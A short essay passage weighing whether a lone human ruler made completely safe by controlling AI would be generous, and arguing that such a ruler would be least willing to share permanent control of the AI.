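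Neither side has much evidence, because no ruler has ever been completely safe. The optimists are probably right that need and fear explain much of past cruelty. But a particular ruler still might not be kind, since the people who fight hardest for absolute power are not a random sample of humanity. A single ruler's faults would also have nothing to balance them.

Even a kind ruler might pay people pensions without sharing power, because a ruler who gave others some permanent control over the AI would no longer be perfectly safe. If the optimists are right that safety makes the ruler generous, that control would be the hardest thing for the ruler to give away.
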